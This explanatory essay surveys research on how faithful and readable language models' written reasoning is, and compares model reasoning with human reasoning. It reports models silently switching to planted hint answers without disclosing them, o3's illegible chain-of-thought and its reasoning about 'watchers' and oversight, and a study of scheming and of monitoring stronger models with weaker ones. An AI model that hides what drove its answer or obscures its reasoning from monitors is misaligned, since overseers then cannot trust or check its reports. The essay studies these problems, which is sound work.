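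Dhoot repeated an experiment of this kind in 2026 on 11 models, including recent ones, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. When given simple hints, every model silently switched to the hinted answer more often than it chose that answer without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. Other hints hid the answer in a small calculation. For example, a model might have to add X and D, numbering the letters from A = 0, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. The sum is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C. Hints like this increased silent switching by no more than 5 percentage points in any model.

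The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 60 questions. The models may also have followed the harder hints less often because they could not decode them or did not try. Encouragingly, when models did follow a hint they could have decoded silently, they usually wrote out the decoding anyway. Dhoot points out that this is a habit, which further training could remove.

How difficult a hint is depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could work out a hint based on the product of two long numbers without writing anything, which most of the other models could not do. The task is easier than it looks, because the hint uses only the product's remainder after dividing by 4, which depends only on each number's last two digits. If models continue to get better at silent reasoning, they will have to show their work on fewer tasks.

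### Can a model detect its own internal states?

A model would give better explanations if it could observe its own computation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can do this to any extent. Because a model can describe an inner life fluently just by imitating people, Lindsey put something into the model's internal activity and checked whether the model could report it.

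He recorded the activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He also told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. In a successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

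Under the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, so it was probably not guessing. The result depended heavily on the layer and the strength of the injection. The model noticed nothing when the injection was too weak, and its output became confused when the injection was too strong. The most capable models Lindsey tested did best, so later models may do better.

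In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model more often said it had meant it. The model therefore seems to use some record of its earlier activity to judge whether it meant a word, but the reasons it gave for saying "bread" were made up.

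Neither result suggests that a model can observe how it adds. That would require following dozens of features through a calculation, which is far more than noticing a strong, artificial signal a fifth of the time.

### People misreport their reasons too

People can't observe how they add either, and they often misreport why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had mattered.

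In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the share of people who gave the expected word, in this case Tide, from 10% to 20%. When asked why, people said, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general ideas about what causes what. When they described some of their experiments to outsiders and asked what would influence a participant, the outsiders' guesses closely matched the participants' own reports. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition was also the one an outsider would have given.

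In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a detail, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had been handed. Researchers call this choice blindness. Claude was not fooled by the comparable trick with "bread" until Lindsey also altered its internal activity.

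The parallel is close for explanations given after the fact, and it also holds when a task forces the work to be shown. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that people are much more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves later, because while thinking aloud they report what they are paying attention to at that moment. Someone doing long division on paper can show exactly how they got the answer. METR's results with difficult clues fit the same pattern.

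The parallel with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers is weaker for many of the planted hints. The shoppers did not know that position had affected them, so they had nothing to conceal. A pupil who copies from an answer key knows where the answer came from, and a teacher would call it cheating if the pupil handed in a derivation that left out the key. When a model names the hint in its reasoning but omits it from its answer, the hint was available in text the model had just written, so the omission can't be due to the limits on introspection that Nisbett and Wilson described.

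## Why does some written reasoning become unreadable?

Some models write reasoning that is hard to follow, which makes it difficult to check for an unmentioned hint. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 moves from a normal remark about tests to "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", then repeats words such as "disclaim" more than ten times. The passage comes from a study of scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing a different aim. That study depended on reading models' reasoning, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* urges developers to keep such reasoning transparent.

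Other models produce different kinds of odd text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, switched between English and Chinese. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, some of the reasoning consisted of broken phrases and stray quotation marks, and some of blocks of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay noticed that nearly every block had exactly 16 dots. Filler dots can let a model do more computation, but because the number rarely varied, the dots are unlikely to be a count of anything.

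These oddities may have different causes, and some make text harder to follow than others. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation. A reader who knows English and Chinese could follow much of what R1-Zero wrote, but a dictionary wouldn't explain how o3 uses the word "vantage".

### A study of 14 models

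In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tried to measure how common the problem is. Jose gave 14 models difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, without the usual answer choices. Ten were reasoning models: six versions of Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B. GPT-4o then graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow. A score of 1 means the text is clear, 3 means it is a little condensed, and anything above 5 means it is hard for a human to monitor.

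All the reasoning models except the Claude ones sometimes wrote illegible text, but returned to clear language for the final answer. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. Reasoning usually began clearly and became less legible as it went on. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1 and R1-Zero were trained, almost never wrote this way, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause.

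Jose tested whether the illegible text was useful by cutting off QwQ's reasoning when its score reached 6 and making the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%. The text after the cut must therefore have contained something useful, but that part may have been readable. Suppose a model has to add 20, 35 and 14. It writes 55, then "marinade" three times, then 69. Cutting the text at the first "marinade" also removes the result of the last addition, which is readable.

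Jose repeated the test with chunks a tenth as long and got similar results, but this doesn't solve the problem, because each cut still removes everything after it. A better test would delete only the odd words. Even then, the model might do worse because it isn't used to text with gaps, so the researcher would ideally train it on the cleaned-up text first.

Harder questions led to more illegible reasoning, even after Jose accounted for its greater length. Models may turn to a private language when ordinary English is not good enough, so Jose collected 100 attempts by QwQ at each question to test whether those with more illegible text were right more often. They were for some questions but were wrong more often for others, and the average correlation between illegibility and correctness was only 0.061. Jose concluded that QwQ made some use of the illegible text but that it was generally no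 better than ordinary language.

### The same model on another server

Because R1 is an open model, many companies host it on their own servers, and Jose's requests had gone to one called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot and usually found its reasoning easy to read, suspected a faulty installation. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three attempts at each, and changed only the hosting company, to Novita. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the paper.

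| R1 hosted by | Scores of 7 or more | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original study) | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (re-run) | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

The first figure in the table differs from the paper's figure of 29.4%, and nostalgebraist could not explain why. On Novita, no attempt scored above 5. Three scored 5 because of faults such as repetitive explanations and complicated chemical notation.

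Both hosts seem to have used the same compressed version of R1, so compression probably doesn't explain the gap. Targon seems to have been at fault, because on the questions that had produced the worst text there, R1 answered incorrectly 78% of the time on Targon and 48% on Novita. According to nostalgebraist, a badly configured server can make R1 produce "token soup", text that looks like words picked at random from the model's vocabulary. DeepSeek itself no longer hosts R1, so nobody can compare either host with the original.

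A server fault therefore probably caused R1's gibberish, so the contrast with DeepSeek-V3 is now only weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. A server fault could also explain why the text got worse as it went on, since each damaged token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow.

Jose replied that the re-run was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said that the grader may have given some high scores to text that was legible but hard to follow, and that comparing the hosts' accuracy before choosing one would have been better. Jose thought the results for QwQ probably depended less on the host, but was not confident.

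They also discussed what the lower accuracy on Targon means. Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning could be worse than clear reasoning and still be better than stopping early. nostalgebraist agreed, and had meant only that the gibberish was no better than clear text. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulties reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and problems using a language model to grade it.

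The re-run did not include R1-Zero, whose language mixing DeepSeek itself had reported. Careless hosting by a third party can't explain o3's vocabulary either, because OpenAI runs that model on its own systems.

### How training can reward nonsense

Reinforcement learning could produce odd text without anyone wanting it, because it usually rewards a whole attempt at once. In GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

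advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The advantage is about 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. In a correct attempt, the step that solved the problem and a stray "marinade" in the next line get the same advantage.

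If "marinade" turned up at random, these effects would cancel out in the long run. But on a hard problem with few correct attempts, training can reinforce a word because it happened to appear in one of them, or because it tends to appear after good reasoning. The model then writes the word more often, which gives it more chances to appear in correct attempts.

Meta seems to have observed unreadable reasoning while training a model for programming. A comment on 1a3orn's essay quotes Meta researchers as saying that gibberish usually earns less reward, so it becomes rarer early in training. It can increase later, when some successful attempts happen to contain it, especially in long software tasks.

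Developers can also try to direct the reward to the tokens that matter. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes one way to do this. It also describes earlier work on the tokens where the model is least certain what to write next, which are often points where the reasoning could go in different directions. Training only on the most uncertain 20% of tokens maintained or improved accuracy, so most of the text that ordinary training rewards may contribute little to what the model learns.

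Sullivan and Koller give a mathematical version of the argument. They define a model's language drift as the average divergence between the text that people would write in response to a prompt and the text that the model writes. When training rewards only correct answers, what counts is

*P*(answer | question) = Σ *P*(reasoning | question) × *P*(answer | question, reasoning)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text. Readable reasoning has no special place in this sum. Sullivan and Koller prove that a model can therefore drift without limit while its reward stays the same or increases. If it learns by imitating worked examples instead, the examples set a limit on how far it can drift.

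The proof shows only that drift can happen. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to what the model already does, which should keep its language fairly normal. Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift occurs when a model has to learn something new, because it has to try behaviour it did not learn in earlier training.

Researchers trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on school mathematics problems, each five times with reinforcement learning and five times on written solutions. Three other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed what answer it would lead to. Llama and Gemma could solve hardly any of the problems before training, and their reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on written solutions. This was not true of Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn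 to stop writing once it had answered.

The result fits the hypothesis, but Qwen differed from the other two in ways besides the novelty of the task, and all the problems came from one collection. The drift was also mild. In one example, a model confused the price of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which is much milder than o3's repeated "illusions". Separate runs of reinforcement learning seemed to drift in different directions. Llama models trained with reinforcement learning had more trouble following one another's reasoning than those trained on written solutions did.

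Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of o3's repetition. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on the scheming study, has read o3's reasoning from several stages of its training. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reports that he thinks the most likely cause is a later stage, in which OpenAI trained the model on examples of reasoning about safety rules. He says the extreme repetition was largely absent before that stage, though some words had already changed meaning. If he is right, training a model to imitate examples can also make its text stranger. This is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's proof, which limits the drift from imitation but does not rule it out.

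### Six explanations

1a3orn suggests six possible causes of strange reasoning, which could act together. Most of them would lead to different results if researchers deleted the odd words.

A model might develop a new language because it works better than English. It could start by using a few words in a slightly unusual sense, as o3 does when it calls the people who might check its work "watchers", and then gradually move further from ordinary usage. If so, deleting the new words should greatly reduce accuracy. Their frequencies should also roughly follow the pattern of human languages, where a few words are very common and most are rare.

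The odd words could also be useless by-products of training, which 1a3orn calls spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology. An athlete who wins several matches in red socks may keep wearing them, and reinforcement learning is much worse than an athlete at working out what caused a success. If the words are by-products, deleting them should make little or no difference to accuracy, and tracing the model's internals should show that they have unusually little influence on other tokens.

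Nonsense might help a model even if it encodes no reasoning. A model that is stuck can't take a break or erase what it has written, and its recent text keeps pulling it back to the same ideas. A few hundred tokens of filler would separate its next attempt from the failed ones. In another passage from o3, the model repeats the same words, writes that it is going insane, and then steps back to reconsider. If this hypothesis is right, odd words should come in long blocks, and deleting them should hurt performance somewhat, especially the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Models that can use tools should write fewer odd words, because they have other ways to break a pattern.

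o3 used the word "marinade" less often on tests of its alignment (6,943 times the rate in ordinary human text) than on science questions (8,344 times). If models were deliberately hiding their thoughts, we would expect the opposite, because they should write more strangely when they expect someone to be checking.

Language might also drift for no particular reason, as it does among people isolated on an island for centuries. The new way of writing would be no better or worse than the old one, so training a model to keep using ordinary language should not make its reasoning worse.

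The sixth possibility is that two habits that work well separately interfere with each other, much as people have trouble naming the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. A model that has learned two conflicting routines can show the conflict only in its text. If so, odd language should appear mainly on unusual questions, such as ones that combine hard problems from two unrelated subjects. This cause alone should not make odd language much more common as training goes on.

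Jose found that QwQ's attempts were no more accurate when they contained more illegible text, which is evidence against the idea that such text is a language that works better than English, at least in that model. Jose favours a version of the by-product hypothesis in which the odd words carry no reasoning but still help trigger the next step. 1a3orn thinks the words might start as by-products, later help the model when it gets stuck, and eventually become part of the reasoning. If so, deleting them could be harmless early in training but harmful later.

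### Does readable reasoning cost accuracy?

To reduce language mixing in R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced the model's performance. The drop suggests that the mixing was not only random drift, although training a model for two goals may make it slightly worse at one of them for many reasons.

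Sullivan and Koller make the much stronger claim that developers will have to accept more and more language drift to keep improving their models this way. They base this on a proof that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. The proof is correct for drift as they define it, but their definition covers the answer as well as the reasoning. If people answer a certain question correctly 60% of the time, a model's divergence from human text grows without limit as its chance of a wrong answer approaches zero, even if it writes every step in perfect English.

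Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift could be entirely in the answers, but argue that if a model wrote the mistaken reasoning that people write and then gave the right answer, its words would no longer mean what they appear to mean. But a model can also improve by writing correct reasoning that most people would not have thought of. Mathematicians do this when they publish new proofs, which other mathematicians can still read. The theorem also doesn't show how much reward a model would lose under a given limit, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested that in an experiment.

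### Readable to whom?

Developers often hide the full reasoning of their commercial models, so outsiders know less about recent ones. Sullivan and Koller cite 2026 work by Panfilov and colleagues, who again found illegible passages in the hidden reasoning of leading models. Claude models did best in Jose's study, but their users now complain about clipped, jargon-filled prose. Someone has built a tool that translates this "Claudish" into plain English.

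Broader measurements have found mixed results. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both, even on difficult tests.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a more practical test, giving weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and checking how well they could finish the task. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the most accurate models and the most efficient ones produced the least helpful text. A strong model can leave out steps that a weaker one needs. This matters for safety because developers often want a cheaper, weaker model to monitor a stronger one.

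Clear text can also fail to show which steps were important. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step mattered to the result, then tested whether the text alone was enough to tell. The text was a reasonably good guide when the final answer was wrong, but almost no help when the answer was right.

Strange text can still be informative. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cites a comparison in which o3 was easier to monitor than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude's prose was much cleaner. OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as its reinforcement learning went on. A monitor that has learned how o3 uses "watchers" can identify passages about oversight even when it can't interpret the surrounding text.

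## How different is this from human thinking?

Odd written reasoning like o3's suggests that language models think in an alien way, while the way Claude 3.5 Haiku picks its rhymes suggests that they think rather like people. Because single examples can support either view, researchers have given people and models the same tasks and compared their behavior.

A person and a model can be equally accurate without reaching their answers in the same way. Suppose each solves 70 of 100 problems. They might fail on the same 30 or have no failures in common. If their errors were unrelated, they would both fail on about nine. Even a model that gets the same problems right as a person might be using a method that works only on that kind of test. Quanta Magazine describes research from the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did very well on visual analogy puzzles by using "surface-level" shortcuts.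 Their scores therefore gave little idea of how they would do on puzzles where the shortcuts fail.

### Content effects

In a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. They must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break it. They do better when the rule is a familiar one, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, even though the logic is the same. Psychologists call this a content effect.

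In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, from 2024, the older language models Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and the large version of PaLM 2 all did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. So did people, though their scores were low on both. People who answered more slowly beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. Two of the larger models did beat chance on the arbitrary rules.

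People can even misapply a rule they can state. In 2013 Gary Lupyan found that people who could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones still often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still said 798 was "less even" than 400. These results make GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 seem a little less alien.

Some human-like errors have disappeared as models have improved. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) tested models on 150 puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to reach its full size, and the question is how long it took to reach half that size. The answer is 59 days, but many people say 30. Early models gave useless answers (GPT-1 replied "a lot"), later ones tended to give the tempting answer, and ChatGPT mostly did not. *Do Large Language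 Models reason like us?* describes the same progression from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It also reports that the questions hardest for people were not always hardest for the models, which suggests that even the models that made human-like errors were only partly like people.

### Do people and models both match patterns?

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) make the strongest recent case that people and AI models reason similarly. They argue that in everyday situations people mostly match patterns too. Their argument responds to critics, who often say that AI models only match patterns, whereas people reason with an abstract model of the world.

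In one study, 142 people and 46 language models answered short problems drawn from a set of 433, each with a choice of two completions. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. It is still north of Ali, whichever way Ali faces. Replacing the painting with a city doesn't change the logic, but people did better with cities. Overall, people got 71% of the problems right.

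The table shows how people and Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, did on eight of the 11 types of problem. The model's score is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so a negative score means the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability.

| Type of problem | People correct | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|
| North, south, east or west of something nearby | 58% | −7.3 |
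| North, south, east or west of something distant | 64% | −2.5 |
| In front of or behind something nearby | 67% | 1.3 |
| An action that should not move an object | 70% | −1.0 |
| In front of or behind something distant | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action that should not change an object's state | 79% | 2.7 |
| An action that moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action that changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |

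The two orders are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.89 across all the types. People were also inconsistent within a type. When Ali turns on the stove while coffee is on the table, 79% of people recognised that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% recognised the same thing about stew. Carelessness doesn't explain all of this, because people in a second group who had got a problem wrong had almost four times the odds of getting it wrong again when they saw it later.

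However, some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of the text. Someone who tells a story about stew and a stove usually wants the listener to imagine cooking. The mistake is then similar to subtracting the small apples in the school problem, and a model trained on people's stories may well make it too.

Similar errors don't prove that similar processes caused them, so Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models. They wanted to separate attention heads that respond to the abstract relation in a problem, such as "north of", from heads that respond to its content, such as the painting. For each problem they wrote three versions with a different relation, which changed the right answer, and three with different content, which did not. They then ran the model on the original problem, replaced the activity of a single head with its activity from one of the altered versions, and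 calculated

effect of the head = *D*(original) − *D*(original with the head's activity replaced)

where *D* is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. A head is content-sensitive if swapping the painting for a mountain has a larger effect than swapping north for south, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse is true.

Next, the researchers trained probes on the activity of the most content-sensitive heads to predict how many people would get a problem right, testing each probe on a problem it had not seen. These predictions were better than those from the abstraction-sensitive heads, and they still added information after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and the frequency of its words. Finally, the researchers set the output of the heads to zero. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads made the model's answers less like people's, while removing abstraction-sensitive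 heads had less of this effect than removing heads at random. The overall pattern was the same across 15 models.

This result follows partly from the definitions. If people do better with coffee than with stew, a head that ignores the difference between coffee and stew can't predict that gap. Removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, and these heads tend to be in earlier layers, which feed all later ones. Some of the lost resemblance to people may therefore come from general damage to the models. Researchers can't switch off the corresponding parts of a person's brain, so the claim that people use the same mechanism rests on the match between their answers and the models'.

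The most capable models fit the theory less well. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, but their answers resembled people's less because they avoided mistakes that people made. Gemma 4 31B was about as accurate as people, but the smaller Gemma 4 12B, which was only 61% accurate, matched the human pattern best.

### Time and tokens

People and reasoning models also tend to work longest on the same problems. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT reported this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave both groups seven kinds of problem, and measured how long people took to respond and how many reasoning tokens the models generated. According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both. ARC, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of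 coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, took the most.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 for DeepSeek-R1 between problems of the same kind, and a correlation of 0.97 between the different kinds. The second figure is striking, but it is calculated from only seven averages.

The finding set off an argument in 2026. Ivan Vankov and colleagues pointed out that GPT-OSS-120B writes at length even about 2 + 2, and that changing its reasoning-effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. They suspected that the length of its text is a learned habit. Marin Dujmović used an analogy with birds and cars, which both take longer to cover longer distances but move in different ways. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is real and that they had not claimed the algorithms were the same.

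Hu and Wang's experiment makes it less likely that the length is only a habit. They compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as those without and with carrying, and the models wrote more tokens for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying made people significantly slower when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar difference. A model that simply wrote more about longer questions would probably not show this pattern. The correlation with human effort also stayed the same at all three effort settings, but this is weak evidence because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic.

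One exception to the general trend is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when squaring a number than when adding numbers and then squaring the result, according to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*.

People and models may also spend their extra effort differently. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the MIT data, including 4,091 attempts by people at 400 ARC puzzles. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle, so that the puzzle's difficulty could not affect the result. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, and contained more phrases like "wait" and "actually" than successful attempts of similar length.

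People seem to give up on some puzzles early. The fastest quarter of their failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. A volunteer who is stuck may get bored or want to go home, but a model has no such reason to stop writing, so the contrast may have more to do with incentives than with how each solves a puzzle. The contrast was also less clear on other kinds of problems. Intuitive reasoning problems showed the same tendency, but on relational problems the result for the models depended on how Wang did the analysis, and each model had made only five to eight mistakes. Each model attempted every puzzle once, so Wang could compare different models on a puzzle but not repeated attempts by the same model.

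### Thinking aloud

The most detailed evidence of a difference comes from what people and models say while they work. Kargupta and colleagues collected 192,709 samples of reasoning from models and 54 from people. The 54 human samples are transcribed recordings of 18 people thinking aloud as they solved problems.

To compare the texts, the researchers listed 28 elements of reasoning from earlier work in cognitive science. Some are properties that good reasoning should have, such as logical coherence. Others are ways of monitoring reasoning, such as self-awareness, which here means judging what one knows and whether one can solve the problem. The list also includes ways of organising knowledge, for instance by cause or place, and operations such as working backwards from the goal. Two people read each human transcript and scored every element as absent, partly present or present. When they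 disagreed, the lower score counted. GPT-4.1 annotated the full collection of model texts, using instructions the team had refined with the human annotations.

The direct comparison used 30 texts annotated by hand. People showed self-awareness more often than models (49% against 19%) and generalised from particular cases more often (54% against 36%). Models worked backwards from the goal more often than people did.

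One problem asks whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. A person correctly answered no in 166 tokens, noting that the two missing squares have the same colour while every domino covers one black square and one white one. DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632 tokens. It listed squares along the diagonal, wrongly claimed that their colours alternate, and then kept going over the same points. The puzzle is famous, so the person may have remembered the trick.

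On a question about healthcare reform, the person produced 2,071 tokens and R1 produced 747. The person looked up types of healthcare system, ranked them, and was surprised by their own ranking. The rules allowed people to search the web and take notes, which gave them more to comment on than memory alone would have.

The large number of model texts makes the models' averages precise, but the human data still come from only 18 people. With at most 30 texts from each side, one text changes a percentage by at least three points. Kargupta and colleagues describe the human recordings as reference points, not a full benchmark. The participants were all educated adults, and talking is different from writing. People leave many steps unsaid, while a reasoning model has to write down intermediate results that it can't work out silently.

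In the larger collection, models used a narrower range of elements on problems with no clear solution, such as dilemmas, than on well-defined ones, although a wider range was associated with success. But GPT-4o judged success on open-ended questions by comparing each answer with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result depends partly on GPT-4o's judgments and Claude's answers.

### Likely, unlikely and in between

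Much everyday reasoning has no right answer. If there has been an accident on the motorway, traffic is probably worse than usual, but it might not be. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 210 such inferences from 0 to 100, with 25 to 30 people rating each one. They then asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate every inference 30 times.

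The models mostly agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but they rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, even when the typical human rating was there. When 30 new people rated 30 of the inferences, their average ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.98, so unpredictability in human ratings doesn't fully explain the difference.

The models' ratings also varied much less than people's, but this is harder to interpret because asking one model 30 times is more like asking one person 30 times than asking 30 people. The missing middle ratings are better evidence of a difference, since the people and the models had the same guide to the scale.

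### Centaur

Researchers can also train a model to behave more like people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained a language model on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. In such an experiment, a participant might choose repeatedly between two slot machines and see the winnings each time. The experiment is written out as text, and the model has to predict the participant's next choice from the instructions and everything that has happened so far.

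The team presents Centaur as a foundation model of human cognition and a step towards a single theory of many kinds of behaviour. Critics object to the word "cognition". *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models only behaviour, because it doesn't propose a mechanism for how people make choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based only on outputs can't distinguish a thinking system from an unthinking one that produces the same outputs. It argues that Centaur's supporters assume functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of.

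The critics are right that good predictions don't show what mechanism produced them. A program could learn that people tend to switch machines after two losses without having anything like disappointment or a belief about luck. Functionalism doesn't justify inferring a mechanism from good predictions either, because most functionalists care about the internal steps as well as the outputs.

Centaur can still help explain behaviour. If it predicts people's choices much better than a psychological theory does, those choices contain a regularity that the theory does not account for. Researchers can also test the internal steps of a model like Centaur, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with Gemma. That would produce a hypothesis about people, which would need separate experiments on people.

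### Alien processes, shared principles or training?

Models may use familiar words while reasoning in ways unlike human thought. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Northeastern University, warns that models may use words that look like English to encode something else. If this were generally true, features with human labels should rarely do what their labels suggest, and models should make mistakes unrelated to those that people make. The swap from Texas to California counts against the first prediction, and Gemma's close match with human errors counts against the second. o3's private use of words such as "watchers" fits Bau's warning better.

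De Varda instead sees odd written reasoning as a similarity between AI systems and people. He notes that an AI system's written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably doesn't happen in language. He thinks people don't use language to think either.

Studdiford and Lupyan favour another possibility, that brains and artificial networks both solve problems by matching a situation to patterns they have learned. If so, people and models should have trouble with the same content, and they often do. But the theory doesn't obviously predict that the best models would become less human-like, that ChatGPT would stop falling for tempting answers, or that models would avoid middling likelihoods. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that stronger models may just match patterns better. That could be true, but a theory is difficult to test if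 it can explain both why models make human errors and why they don't.

Or the differences might come mainly from training data and the format of the task. If so, changing a model's training or instructions should make it more or less human-like, even if the network's design stays the same. Several results fit this prediction. On the ARC puzzles, the length of DeepSeek-V3's answers did not correlate positively with the time people took, but the length of answers from R1, which DeepSeek trained from V3, did. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models trained to imitate a reasoning model's text still reasoned at length, but the average correlation with human effort fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Telling GPT-3-era models to think step by step also reduced their human-like mistakes.

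Instructions don't always help. When Kargupta and colleagues told models to follow the reasoning patterns that went with success, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by an average of 22.5%, but a much smaller model's fell by 52.6%. On design problems, every model scored zero. The missing middle ratings persisted even when people and models worked in the same format, so any explanation would have to come from training.

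Training data could explain the similarities just as well. A model trained on millions of people's mistakes might reproduce them without sharing their causes. Studdiford and Lupyan tried to rule this out by allowing for how common each problem's phrases were and how hard the text was for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to predict. These are crude measures of what a modern model learns from its training data. A stricter test would need a model trained on no human writing, which couldn't understand the questions.

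## How well can people predict what a system will do?

Small models such as Gemma 4 12B tend to fail on the same everyday problems as people, so someone who knows where people go wrong can partly predict where such a model will go wrong. Most users don't have data on human error rates, though, and instead judge what else a model can do from its answers to a few questions.

### Judging by a hard problem

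People judge one another's abilities by assuming that someone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones it builds on. A student who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions, because schools teach fractions first and calculus uses them constantly. An employer can therefore ask a candidate one hard question and skip the easy ones.

A language model learns about fractions and calculus from the same text, and it doesn't necessarily master the easier subject first. People who judge a model by its success on hard problems can therefore overestimate how well it will do on easy ones. GPT-5.2 solved an olympiad triangle problem every time, but the later GPT-5.4 often advised walking rather than driving to have new tyres put on a car, even though the car has to be there.

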